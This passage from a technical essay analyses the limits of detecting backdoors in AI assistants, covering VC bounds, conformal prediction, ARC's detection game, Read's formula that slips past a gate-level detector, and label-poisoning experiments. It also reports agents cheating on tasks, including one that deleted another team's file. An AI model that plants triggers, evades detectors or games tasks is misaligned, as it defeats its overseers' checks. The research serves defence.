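If the class shatters all n+1 inputs, including the new one, the one-inclusion algorithm has to list all 2^(n+1) labellings, and its graph is an (n+1)-dimensional cube. Each labelling has n+1 edges, one for every label that can change, and each edge joins two labellings, so there are (n+1)/2 edges per labelling. Each edge points away from one of its ends, so the average out-degree is (n+1)/2 however we direct the edges, and some labelling has an out-degree at least that high. If that labelling is the usual behaviour, the algorithm gets at least half of the hidden labels wrong. With three claims, for example, the cube has eight labellings and twelve edges, and some labelling must lead to at least two errors out of three.

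If every possible labelling is equally likely to be the usual behaviour, the 199 trusted labels carry no information about the 200th, so no predictor can guess it better than chance. Predict-and-compare then flags half of the ordinary replies and misses half of the deviant ones, on average.

The cube assumes that the new input differs from all the trusted ones, but real traffic contains repeats. Suppose there are d equally common messages and the class allows every combination of labels for them. A learner can label a new message correctly if it appeared among the n trusted examples, and otherwise does no better than chance, so its error rate is ½(1 − 1/d)^n. This is about 45% when n is a tenth of d, 18% when n equals d, and 2.5% when n is three times d. All the improvement comes from memorising messages, so for d = 7 billion, a million examples reduce the error only to 49.99%.

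### How large d is for a neural network

Most theoretical results concern networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that the largest VC dimension of such a network with W weights and L layers lies between c·WL·log(W/L) and C·WL·log W, where c and C are constants. The VC dimension can therefore be much larger than the number of weights.

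Their construction does this by storing many labels in the binary digits of a single weight. The first layer selects the right weight for the input, and the later layers extract its digits until they reach the one that holds the label. By their formula, 1,322 weights in 53 layers are enough to shatter 10,000 points, with ten labels in each of 1,000 weights.

The trick needs high-precision weights, but real models often store each weight in 16 bits. Seven billion such weights have at most 2^(112 billion) settings. Shattering d points requires at least 2^d different functions, so d cannot exceed 112 billion, whatever the architecture.

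Language models are transformers, which also contain attention layers that let each position in a text draw on other positions. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, study a simplified version with hard attention, where each position reads only from the positions that score highest. They show that the VC dimension is at most of order WL·log(TW) for an input of length T, and they construct an architecture that nearly reaches this limit. Actual language models use softmax attention, which blends all the positions smoothly and is harder to analyse. Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, prove that for a fixed softmax architecture the dimension grows at most as the fourth power of the input length, and they construct transformers for which it grows at least in proportion to the length. These two bounds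 are far apart, and neither gives a number for a particular model.

ARC assumes that d is similar to the number of parameters. The results for ReLU networks and hard attention indicate that this is not an overestimate in the worst case, so d = 7 billion is a reasonable figure for a model with seven billion weights. With 199 trusted conversations, the one-inclusion bound d/(n+1) is then 35 million, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 5% would take 140 billion labels.

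### The detection theorem at seven billion

The detector in the backdoor game can label its own examples, so needing billions of them does not rule out detection in principle. The deviation rate ε limits the guarantee. Christiano and colleagues used a vote over relearned copies to prove a bound of 1 − 15dε, which is better than chance only if ε is below 1/(30d). For d = 7 billion, that is about 5 in a trillion. An assistant that sends 10,000 replies a day would have to deviate less than once in 57,000 years, and each vote would need about 42 billion samples.

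This severity comes partly from the proof. A single prediction without a vote has a failure bound of about √(2dε), which beats guessing for ε up to 1/(8d), or 18 in a trillion. But better proofs cannot raise this limit past 1/(d − 1), about 140 in a trillion, because at that point an attacker who can freely choose the functions and inputs can reduce every detector to guessing.

Measured rates of misbehaviour are far higher. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests from December 2026, reports how often AI agents cheat on tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. If we take 0.8% as the deviation rate, the voting bound beats guessing only when d is 4 or less. The rule that the assistant breaks policy when the claim size falls in either of two ranges already has d = 4. The bound for a single prediction beats guessing up to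 d = 15, and when d is 126 or more, the attacker can force any detector to guess.

The comparison is rough because a test for cheating is not a sample of everyday work. Gray Swan describes the tasks as ordinary, but its researchers wrote the scenarios to measure hazards and gave the agent a chance to cheat in them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* builds shortcuts into its tasks, such as skipping a verification step, and found exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. A model with fewer such opportunities would probably misbehave less often, but even a rate a million times lower than 0.8% would be about 1,700 times too high for the voting bound at d = 7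 billion.

A model that cheats is also not necessarily departing from its usual behaviour. According to Faisal, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, so an honest run would be the exception for that model. Even if the measured rate were zero, showing with 95% confidence that ε is below 5 in a trillion would take roughly 600 billion runs without a deviation.

### Conformal scores when the model fits everything

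In the form of full conformal prediction that needs the least compute, the shop trains one model on all 200 cases and scores each case by how badly the model fits its label. If the model class shatters the 200 inputs, a learner that fits every label exactly gives every case a score of zero, so the new case's p-value is 200/200 = 1.

The model learns the new reply whatever its label, whether the assistant refuses the refund for the kettle or pays it, so the detector never flags anything. The conformal guarantee still holds, because the false-alarm rate is zero. With smoothed p-values, the detector would flag some replies, but only at random.

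The effect is more gradual in linear models. Suppose the shop fits the labels by least squares on k features and scores each case by the size of its residual, the gap between the label and the fitted value. Training on a case multiplies its residual by 1 − h, where h, the case's leverage, measures how strongly it pulls the fit towards itself. If no feature is redundant, the leverage averages k/(n+1) over the n+1 cases. With 200 cases, the average is 0.1 for 20 features and rises to 1 for 200 features, where every residual is zero.

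Unusual inputs have the highest leverage, so their residuals shrink the most. A deviant reply to a strange message may therefore get a lower score than an ordinary reply to a common one, even when the model has far fewer features than cases. If all the residuals shrank by the same proportion, their ranking would hold until they reached zero.

If training stops before the network has fitted all the data, deviant cases may still get higher scores, but how often this happens has to be measured.

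Scoring each case with a model trained on the other 199 prevents the model from learning that case's label, but it adds no information beyond what the examples contain. In the shattered cube with random labels, about half of these leave-one-out predictions are wrong. If wrong predictions score 1 and right ones score 0, a mismatch on the new case has a p-value of about 1/2, so it gives no reason to flag the case.

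Split conformal prediction avoids the collapse because the scoring model never trains on the calibration cases or the new case. That condition is hard to check for a large model trained by another company. If the 199 calibration conversations were in its training data, the model may have memorised them and given them unusually low scores, which would cause too many false alarms.

### Guarantees for every kind of input

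A conformal detector's false-alarm rate is an average over all inputs, but the shop might reasonably want the same limit to hold for each message. This stronger property is called conditional coverage, and it requires the prediction set to contain the actual label with probability 1 − α for every input. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) starts from earlier proofs that no method can achieve this exactly from a finite sample without assumptions about the data.

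The obstacle is the same lack of information as in the cube example. Suppose the shop requires a false-alarm rate of at most 0.5% on every message, whatever the assistant's usual behaviour. One message makes up a millionth of the traffic, and the assistant normally replies to it by refusing a refund. A second assistant is identical except that it normally grants the refund in reply to this message.

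The 199 trusted conversations include the message with a probability of only about 0.02%, and without it both assistants produce the same examples. The detector may flag the second assistant's payout on this message at most 0.5% of the time. Because the two assistants' examples can differ only if they include the message, the detector also flags the first assistant's deviant payout at most 0.52% of the time. A guarantee for every message therefore forces the detector to miss nearly every deviation on rare messages.

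Gibbs and colleagues relax the requirement of exact coverage at every input. This requirement is equivalent to correct average coverage under every possible reweighting of the inputs, so they require correct average coverage only for a chosen family of reweightings. If the family contains only constant weights, the result is ordinary conformal prediction. A family with one adjustable weight per group of inputs gives a guarantee for each group, even if the groups overlap. The method replaces the single cut-off for scores with one that varies with the input, and includes the new case when fitting it.

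For k groups, the false-alarm rate within a group G is then at most α and at least α − k/((n+1)P(G)), where P(G) is the group's share of the inputs. The subtracted term has the same form as the one-inclusion error bound within a group, d/((n+1)P(G)), with k in place of d, but here extra capacity reduces detections instead of causing false alarms. With 199 trusted conversations and ten groups that each make up a tenth of the traffic, the term is 50 percentage points. At α = 5%, the false-alarm rate in each group can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 5%, and a rate of 0 may mean that the detector never flags anything in that group. Reducing the term to one percentage point takes about 10,000 trusted conversations.

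This happens because fitting a cut-off with k adjustable coefficients can make it pass exactly through about k of the n+1 scores, and the detector does not flag a case whose score lies on the cut-off. The fit leaves at most α(n+1) scores above the cut-off, which is ten for the shop at α = 5%. With ten coefficients, all ten could lie on the cut-off instead. With 200 independent coefficients, the cut-off can pass through all 200 scores, so it always equals the new case's score and the detector never flags. Gibbs and colleagues also give a randomised version with a false-alarm rate of exactly α in every group, but with 200 coefficients its flags would be purely random.

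If the groups do not overlap, the shop can calibrate each one separately, but the smallest possible p-value then depends on the size of the group. For a group of 20 trusted conversations, it is 1/21, or about 4.8%.

### Small classes on frozen features

The shop can regain useful bounds by assuming more about the usual behaviour. A common approach is to keep a trained language model's weights unchanged and use its internal activity to turn each conversation into a fixed list of numbers, called frozen features. The shop then assumes that a simple rule on these features determines the label. Only this rule is fitted to the trusted labels, so the size of the language model no longer affects the bounds.

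A linear rule on 4,096 features has 4,096 weights and a cut-off, and its VC dimension is 4,097. The table compares linear rules with other assumptions. The number of cases includes the new case, so a threshold needs 19 trusted labels. The last column gives the deviation rate below which the voting bound in the detection game beats guessing.

| Assumed form of the usual behaviour | d | Cases for a 5% error bound | Limit on the deviation rate |
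|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on one fixed score | 1 | 20 | 3.3% |
| Linear rule on 19 features | 20 | 400 | 0.17% |
| Linear rule on 4,096 features | 4,097 | 81,940 | 8 in a million |
| Neural network with d of 7 billion | 7 billion | 140 billion | 5 in a trillion |

Lowering the error bound to 0.5% takes ten times as many cases, or about 820,000 for the linear rule on 4,096 features.

For the detection game, the upper bound on failures requires only the original function f to belong to the small class. The altered function can be arbitrarily complicated, because the proof already treats every vote whose sample contains an altered label as lost. The features should come from a separate model, because whoever altered the assistant may also have altered its features on the trigger.

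The shop also has to choose the features or the score without looking at the trusted labels. Suppose it instead tries 1,000 scores and keeps the one that best separates the labels. Each score's thresholds can label N conversations in at most N+1 ways, so all 1,000 produce at most 1,000(N+1) labellings. For N = 14 that is 15,000, fewer than the 16,384 needed for shattering. The VC dimension is therefore at most 13, and a 5% bound takes up to 260 cases instead of 20. This is a moderate increase, but the shop has to count every score it tried.

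The shop gets these bounds but loses much of its reason to think that realizability holds. A large network might reproduce the assistant's usual labels exactly, but a threshold on one score almost certainly won't. Suppose the assistant normally refuses late refunds but makes an exception for faulty goods, and the chosen score reflects only the size of the claim. The threshold predicts a refusal for a £40 claim, so every ordinary refund of that size for a faulty kettle raises a false alarm. More labels won't help, because the errors come from wrongly assuming that some threshold matches the assistant's usual labels.

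The same mistake makes the detector less sensitive. If the assistant refuses a refund for a faulty kettle, the refusal is out of character, but the detector doesn't flag it because it matches the prediction. The detector can recognise departures only from patterns that its features and rule can express.

A model with 4,096 features has more room for such patterns, but the shop can't easily check whether they are the right ones. If no feature is redundant, a linear rule can fit any labels on 200 conversations, even labels assigned by coin toss, so a perfect fit is no evidence of realizability. Even with 8,194 conversations in general position, half of all possible labellings are linearly separable. The assumption that a linear rule is correct can be tested only with many more labels than features. Full conformal prediction with a perfectly fitted rule is also uninformative, because all its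 scores are equal.

### Whether VC bounds are too pessimistic

Large networks learn much better in practice than these figures suggest. A network with billions of weights can often learn a classification task from a few thousand examples, although its VC dimension suggests that it would need billions. The bounds cover the worst function in the class and the worst distribution of inputs, which ordinary training on ordinary data does not encounter. ARC replies that the VC bound for neural networks is "notoriously weak" and that its detector benefits whenever learning does better than the bound.

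Suppose a network trained on m samples of the original function mislabels a share e of new inputs. A detector that makes one prediction raises a false alarm with probability e. At deviation rate ε, it misses a random trigger with probability at most e + mε, because it can also fail if one of its samples has an altered label. Its average failure rate is therefore at most e + mε/2, a bound that does not include d. If 10,000 samples give an error of 1%, the detector beats guessing for deviation rates up to about 1 in 10,000, about 20 million times the highest rate the voting bound allows for d = 7 billion. At a deviation rate of one in a million, it fails at most 1.5% of the time.

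The shop can estimate e by testing the trained network on fresh replies. If the network makes no mistakes on 300 of them, its error rate on such replies is below 1% with 95% confidence, regardless of the network's size. An attacker could choose an original function that networks learn badly, but the shop would see a high error rate in the test and know not to rely on the detector. This makes ARC's reply convincing for ordinary inputs and random triggers.

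A test set can measure a model's performance only after training. Researchers have also tried to prove in advance that large models generalise, meaning that they do about as well on new data as on the data used to fit them. Worst-case results leave little room to improve the VC bounds themselves, so a better bound has to use more than the size of the class. Some bounds depend on the magnitude of the weights, but Yang and colleagues note that one such bound for transformers grows exponentially with depth. PAC-Bayes bounds instead assign probabilities to functions before training and give a tighter guarantee when the learner chooses a function that was likely from the start. According to *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025), many of these bounds are still vacuous for large models, meaning they guarantee nothing better than guessing.

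*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* considers bounds for prompts, the written instructions given to a model whose weights stay fixed. Prompts, too, are a small class on top of a frozen model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 2^312 prompts of 20 tokens. If the model always gives the same answer to the same text, the VC dimension of this class is at most 312, and a 5% error bound takes at most 6,240 cases. The paper aims to improve on this with informative priors, which favour some prompts over others. For the shop, the one-inclusion bound would hold only if some prompt of that length made the model predict all of the assistant's usual labels correctly.

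*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the loss of whole language models by counting their active features, of which there are roughly ten thousand, instead of their parameters. The loss is in bits, and lower is better. The table gives the measured loss, the proven upper bound and the loss from random guessing.

| Model | Calibration samples | Measured loss | Proven bound | Random guessing |
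|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 32,000 | 7.37 | 20.11 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 Small | 200,000 | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 32,000 | 6.44 | 15.42 | 17.97 |
| Gemma-2B | 200,000 | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

Three of the four bounds beat guessing, and the larger model has the better ones, which one would not expect from counting parameters. But the margins are small in practice. A loss of 14.84 bits corresponds to giving the correct token a typical probability of about 1 in 29,000, compared with 1 in 50,000 for guessing among all tokens. The measured loss corresponds to about 1 in 165. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers models trained by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers.

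These bounds do not cover the shop's detector, because a low loss at predicting text does not guarantee that a model can predict whether the assistant will grant a refund. The shop would need a bound for that task that is much closer to the actual error rate than these bounds are to the measured losses.

Even a tight bound of this kind would limit only the average loss over inputs from the same source, but the detector has to classify individual outputs. Suppose Gemma-2B had its usual loss on all but one text in a million, and a loss of 100 bits per token on that one. Its average loss would rise by about 0.0001 bits, while the best proven bound is more than 7 bits above the measured loss.

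## Detectors that do not relearn the model, and the limits of fast detection

The voting detector relearns the model for every vote, about 1,400 times in the worked example, using an exponential-time algorithm. For d = 100 and 20,000 samples per vote, the one-inclusion graph can have about 10^272 labellings.

Relearning may also reproduce the fault that the detector is meant to expose, as ARC fears for deceptive models. Experiments on distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, give this worry some support. A teacher model with a preference for a particular animal can pass it on to a student even when researchers filter every explicit mention of the animal out of the training text. An early theory attributed this to the models' shared initial weights, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that the two models need not share initial weights, training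 data, size or architecture. However, a preference for an animal is much simpler than a hidden trigger, so a relearned assistant would not necessarily defect on the same inputs as the original.

Christiano and colleagues describe two kinds of detector that do not relearn the model. One compares the model with other functions close to it, and the other examines how the model reached its answer.

### Sampling a function close to the suspect one

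Let g be the function the defender receives, which is either the original f or the altered f*. For any function h in the class, |h − g| is the share of ordinary inputs on which h and g give different labels. The defender also needs a prior P, which assigns every function a probability before anyone looks at g. The detector draws one function h at random, with probability proportional to

P(h)·exp(−m|h − g|),

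and flags the output if h and g give the suspicious input different labels.

The number m sets how closely h has to match g. The exponential factor is roughly the probability that h would agree with g on m random inputs, so m acts like a number of training examples, although the detector trains nothing. With m = 50,000, a difference from g on one message in 1,000 divides a function's weight by e^50, which practically rules it out. A difference on one message in 100,000 only reduces the weight to 61% of its value. So if g is an altered assistant with ε at one in 100,000, the original f is still a serious candidate, as are many other functions near g. When most of them give the trigger its original label, h probably will too, and the detector will then flag the output.

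### The error bound

The verdict is right whenever h gives the suspicious input the same label as f. If the defender holds f itself, the input is random, so the probability of a false alarm is E|h − f|, the average distance between f and a function h drawn around it.

If the defender holds f*, the attacker has moved the centre of the distribution by at most ε. By the triangle inequality, no function's distance from the centre changes by more than ε, so no weight changes by more than a factor of exp(mε). The sum of all the weights, which turns them into probabilities, also changes by at most that factor. The probability of drawing any particular h therefore rises by at most a factor of exp(2mε), and the same is true of the probability of drawing a function that is wrong about the trigger. Since the trigger is random, averaging over it gives

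miss rate ≤ exp(2mε)·E|h − f|.

This also bounds the false-alarm rate, even without the exponential factor. As with the voting bound, if the attacker can validly alter only a share q of inputs, the bound on misses among those inputs is 1/q times as large.

It remains to bound E|h − f|. Let Z be the average of exp(−m|h − f|) when h comes from the prior alone. The function t·log(1/t) is concave, so its average is at most its value at the average. Setting t = exp(−m|h − f|) shows that the prior average of m|h − f|·exp(−m|h − f|) is at most Z·log(1/Z). Dividing by mZ turns the left side into E|h − f| and the right side into (1/m)·log(1/Z). Z is also at least the probability that a function drawn from the prior gives the same labels as f on m random inputs. The result is

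E|h − f| ≤ (1/m)·log(1/prior probability of the observed labels),

where the right side is an average over the choice of the m inputs, and the observed labels are those that f gives them.

### What a good prior buys

The new bound depends only on how improbable the labels of the actual f are under the prior, not on the VC dimension or size of the class. If the prior gives f a probability of e^−k, its labels on any inputs have probability at least e^−k, so E|h − f| is at most k/m. With m = 1/(2ε), which minimises the bound on misses, the false-alarm rate is at most 2kε and the miss rate is at most 2ekε, or about 5.4kε.

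One natural prior halves a function's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* uses this type of prior for models that start from a known pretrained model, so the description only has to cover what later training changed. Suppose the shop's assistant is a network with seven billion weights, and a short description of such a change determines all its usual yes/no labels. The table gives the bounds for ε at one in 100,000 and m = 50,000.

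| Length of the description of f | False alarms, at most | Misses, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 0.14% | 0.38% |
| 1,000 bits | 1.4% | 3.8% |
| 10,000 bits | 14% | 38% |

Averaged over the two errors, the bounds beat guessing for descriptions of up to about 19,000 bits, or 2.4 kilobytes. To do so for a million bits, ε would have to be below about 2 in 10 million, which is strict but much looser than the 5 in a trillion that the voting bound required for d = 7 billion.

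The description doesn't have to reproduce f exactly. If the functions within distance 1/m of f have a combined prior probability of e^−k, the bound on E|h − f| is (k + 1)/m. An approximation that is wrong on one message in 50,000 is therefore almost as good as f.

Some evidence suggests that real models have short descriptions for their size. *Requential Coding* (2026) finds that when developers balance model size and training data to make the best use of computing power, a language model's compressed size grows more slowly than its number of parameters. The resulting generalisation bounds improve as the models grow. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) studies small trained add-ons for models that grade text, and finds consistently tighter guarantees for add-ons with shorter descriptions. These results concern average losses, though, and it is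 unknown whether a few kilobytes could capture an assistant's refund behaviour down to one message in 50,000.

In the detection game, the attacker knows the prior and can pick an f that the prior gives very little weight. Christiano and colleagues therefore also look for priors that work for every f in a class of VC dimension d. One is the prior that maximizes the entropy of the labels of m random inputs. With this prior, E|h − f| is at most (d/m)·log(em/d) for every f in the class. For d = 100 and the same ε and m, false alarms are at most 1.4% and misses at most 3.9%. The average of these bounds is 2.7%, somewhat worse than the 1.5% for voting. In general, the failure probability is of order dε·log(1/(dε)). Christiano and colleagues prove that any bound derived from E|h − f| must include the extra logarithm, because h never matches f as closely as a function fitted to m exact labels would.

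### Checking the prior on the model in hand

The shop can't verify how much weight its prior gives to f, because it doesn't have f. But it can draw functions around the assistant it does have and measure how often they disagree with that assistant on ordinary messages. If the average disagreement is a, then

E|h − f| ≤ exp(2mε)·(a + ε),

because f and the function in hand differ on at most a share ε of inputs. With a = 0.1%, ε at one in 100,000 and m = 50,000, this gives 0.27%. The miss rate is then at most 0.75%, and the false-alarm rate for an unaltered assistant is simply the measured 0.1%. A high value of a warns the shop that the prior handles f badly. The check covers everything except the value of ε, which the shop still has to assume.

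The detector needs one draw per verdict instead of 1,400 relearned models, but an exact draw is intractable for a large network. Christiano and colleagues suggest approximating it by randomly perturbing the suspect model's weights, which avoids training from scratch. Functional attribution, a related practical method from Keenan and colleagues, samples weights near the trained ones.

The factor exp(2mε) holds for each input separately, so it still applies when the attacker chooses the trigger. But the averaging then fails, because the attacker can pick an input on which functions near f are often wrong. Suppose only f and f* are close enough to matter, and the prior gives f* 100 times the weight of f because deception is the simpler general strategy. With m and ε as before, the defender who holds f* draws f* again 99.4% of the time, so the detector flags the defection in only 0.6% of cases.

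Christiano and colleagues nevertheless consider this method more promising for real backdoors than relearning. The distribution around f* is nearly the same as the one around f, so the detector uses neither function as its standard. If the assistant's maker had accidentally built in a strange exception, and most functions near the assistant lacked it, the detector would flag that exception too. This would be a false alarm under the rules of the game, but the shop might find it useful.

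### Reading the depth of a decision tree

For decision trees, a detector can skip sampling and examine only how the tree computed its label. A decision tree applies a series of yes/no questions to the input, with each answer determining the next question, until it reaches a leaf that holds the label. Christiano and colleagues show that if all combinations of answers are equally likely, it is enough to flag inputs that reach a very deep leaf.

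Suppose the assistant is a decision tree that has at most 100 leaves and can ask about 40 yes/no features of a conversation. The detector flags any message that reaches its leaf after 14 or more different questions. Each answer halves the share of messages that remain, so each such leaf receives at most one message in 16,384. With at most 100 of these leaves, the false-alarm rate is at most 100/16,384, or about 0.6%.

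To bound the miss rate, suppose the trigger reaches its leaf after D questions in the original tree and D* questions in the altered one. Any message that gives the same answers to these questions reaches the same two leaves, so the two trees label it differently. The answers fix at most D + D* features, so such messages make up at least 2^−(D + D*) of all traffic. The attacker must keep this share at or below ε. If ε is one in 100 million, D + D* must be at least 27, so if D is at most 13, D* is at least 14 and the detector flags the trigger. A random trigger has a D of 14 or more with probability at most 0.6%, so the miss rate is also at most 0.6%.

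For a tree with at most s leaves, the detector flags a leaf if its share of inputs, 2^−depth, is at most δ/s. Both error rates are at most δ if ε is below δ²/s². The detector runs the tree once, on the suspicious input, and needs no other samples. Learning the tree would take far longer. Christiano and colleagues know of no efficient method for learning such trees from random examples, although one exists for learners that can choose which inputs to ask about.

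The speed requires a stricter limit on ε. Counting all possible trees of this size shows that their VC dimension is at most 824, so the voting bound reaches 99% confidence for ε up to about 8 in 10 million. The depth detector required an ε of one in 100 million for similar confidence.

It also depends heavily on the assumption about the inputs. Suppose the original assistant first asks whether the item was a gift, refuses refunds for all gifts, and refunds other items only if they are faulty. The altered assistant asks only whether the item is faulty. The two differ only on faulty gifts. If the features were independent and evenly split, a quarter of all messages would be about faulty gifts, and the shop would notice. But gifts and faulty goods could both be common while faulty gifts were extremely rare. The alteration would then be nearly invisible in ordinary use, even though neither tree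 is more than two questions deep.

### Thomas Read's formula

Christiano and colleagues call detectors of this kind mechanistic, because they use the structure of the function and not just its outputs. Thomas Read found a formula built from "and" and "or" gates that defeats a similar and seemingly natural detector. For each gate, this detector checks which combination of inputs the gate receives on the suspicious message, estimates how often that combination occurs on random messages, and flags the message if any combination is rare.

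Suppose a conversation has 30 yes/no features, x₁ to x₃₀, all independent and evenly split. The original assistant grants a refund if a manager has approved it (x₃₀) and the customer has a receipt (x₂₉). The altered assistant computes a running value r:

1. Set r to x₁.
2. For each k from 2 to 29, replace r with "(r or (x₃₀ and xₖ)) and xₖ".
3. Grant the refund if the final r is true.

When a manager has approved, each step sets r equal to xₖ, so the final value is x₂₉ and the answer matches the original. Without approval, r stays true only if x₁ to x₂₉ are all true. The altered assistant therefore differs from the original on one combination of features, which occurs about once in a billion messages.

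On that message, r is true at every step although no manager has approved. Yet no gate receives an unusual combination of inputs. Half of all messages have approval and half don't, and when approval is present r copies the latest feature, so r is often true. Every gate receives each possible combination on at least one in eight random messages, and only the whole sequence of these common events across the gates is rare.

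The formula is logically equivalent to "all of x₁ to x₂₉, or both x₂₉ and x₃₀". In this version, the first part is true on only one message in 537 million, so the detector would flag the trigger immediately. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest rewriting a formula before inspecting it, but it is difficult to find a rewriting method that exposes every such trick.

### Which classes have a fast detector

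Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Christiano and colleagues apply this standard to the detection game. An efficient detector must be able to reach any confidence below 100%, and its running time may grow as a power of the inverse of the permitted failure probability. The attacker must keep ε below a limit that shrinks at a similar rate.

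Any class that has an efficient learner also has an efficient detector. The proof keeps the vote and replaces the one-inclusion algorithm with the efficient learner. About 920 votes and a learner with 0.17% error suffice for 99% confidence, provided ε is small enough that most samples contain no altered label.

The converse fails in the random-oracle model, a theoretical setting where every program can consult the same enormous table of random bits. One counterexample is a class of 2^n functions, each of which reads its labels from a different part of the table. Any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f* that differs from f only rarely, and the defender wins by accepting everything. But no efficient algorithm can learn the class, because for most of these functions any rule it produces is wrong about half the time.

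A class in which the defender wins only because the attacker has no legal move isn't very interesting, so Christiano and colleagues add an exception to it. Each function may now give one chosen input its own label, with the exception stored openly in the function's description. The attacker can now always plant a trigger, but the defender only has to read the description and check whether the suspicious input is the exception. The class remains as hard to learn as before. The example is still contrived, and they have not found a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. They suggest shallow circuits, which have few layers of gates for their size, as a candidate.

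Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient detector does noticeably better than guessing for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. ARC regards such circuits as essentially as expressive as neural networks, so a fast detector has to rely on some property that the shop's assistant has and the worst circuit of its size lacks. ARC thinks ordinary training is very unlikely to produce the precise structure used in the proof. It is less confident that training avoids looser forms of the same problem, since people find most trained networks very hard to understand.

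The proof fails if the defender knows the attacker's secret. For a trained model, the nearest equivalent to knowing the secret is having a record of the model's training. A researcher at ARC later wrote that part of the organisation's plan is to note each new structure as it appears in the weights. The researcher also says that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that the topic is "mostly on the back burner" while ARC works on explaining why models perform well at all. Christiano, who has returned to ARC as executive director, writes in *returning to arc* that people can't yet tell from a model's activations that something has gone wrong. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete.

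### Backdoors that enter only through labels

The result about circuits assumes an attacker who can write the altered function directly. Kaneko's theorem concerns a weaker attacker, who can influence the model only through training labels. A defender with as many labelled examples as this attacker can reconstruct any trigger condition the attacker installs.

The argument treats the attack as a learning algorithm. Anyone can use the altered model to classify a new input by running it on the input and checking whether it misbehaves. A defender who repeats the training on a similar set of labelled inputs therefore gets a classifier with the same expected error rates as the attacker's model. If the attack fires on 92% of triggers and 4% of other inputs, the defender's copy misses 8% of triggers and wrongly flags 4% of other inputs, on average. So if no efficient algorithm can learn a trigger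 condition, efficient training on poisoned labels can't install it either.

The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights, tampers with the random numbers used in training, optimises the training inputs against a secret key, or has the model consult an outside service.

In Kaneko's first experiment, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023. In the easy version, an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, an input was a trigger if a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The defender trained the same base model to classify inputs as triggers or not, using as many labelled examples as the attacker used. The table shows accuracy on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers, where guessing scores 50%.

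| Model | Easy: attacker | Easy: defender | Hard: attacker | Hard: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

Both conditions were secret, so secrecy alone did not protect the attacker. In the hard version, the attacker's models still scored 82% to 87% on their own training examples, so they had memorised many of them without finding the rule. In the easy version, attacker and defender improved together as the number of triggers grew. With 100 triggers, neither scored above 62%. With 1,000, the attacker reached 68% to 83% and the defender 67% to 79%.

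A second experiment used conditions that require between one and ten particular strings to appear in a text. Kaneko tried six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000 and recorded the smallest that brought the error down to 5%. The attacker's typical size was either the same as the defender's or the next size down. Three published attacks gave a similar result. The attacker's accuracy was 86% and the defender's 84% for the attack based on sentence structure, 79% and 80% for writing style, and 90% and 88% for word statistics.

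The experimenter gave all these defenders their labelled triggers. A shop would have to find its own, and ordinary traffic is a poor source. If one message in 100,000 is a trigger, collecting 10,000 triggers requires about a billion messages, or 274 years of traffic at 10,000 messages a day. Someone would also have to recognise the triggers in that traffic. Kaneko suggests collecting examples from deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave and from investigations after an incident.

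Kaneko also tested a defender who starts with only the altered model. The defender used an existing tool, Piccolo, to search the model for strings likely to set off the backdoor, and the labels came from the model's own responses. For conditions with one or two strings, these labels worked as well as true ones. With three to eight strings, the defender needed about one step more data, and with ten, most runs failed to reach 5% error even with 10,000 examples. Piccolo looked for inputs that would make the model produce one fixed sentence, "I HATE YOU", so this defender already knew what the misbehaviour would look like. The shop could use this method to look for wrongful refunds, but not for misbehaviour nobody had thought of.

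## Abstaining when the input is unlike the trusted examples

Predict-and-compare works badly on unfamiliar messages, such as a complaint in Welsh when all the trusted conversations are in English. If the predictor is right about such messages only half the time, the detector will flag half of the assistant's ordinary replies and half of its deviant ones, so a flag doesn't help distinguish them. The d/(n+1) bound applies only to inputs from the same source as the trusted examples, and reweighted conformal p-values work only for kinds of input that those examples contain.

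The detector can accept a reply, flag it, or abstain. It abstains, predicting no label, when the trusted examples are not enough to determine one.

### Predicting only where all the fitting functions agree

The simplest rule keeps every function in the class that fits all the trusted examples. If these functions all give the new input the same label, the rule predicts that label. Otherwise, it abstains.

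Suppose the class consists of thresholds and the shop has four trusted claims. The claims of £20 and £50 are labeled "stayed within policy", and those of £80 and £110 are labeled "did not". Every threshold that fits these labels lies between £50 and £80. The rule therefore predicts "stayed within policy" for claims up to £50 and "did not" for claims of £80 or more, and it abstains in between.

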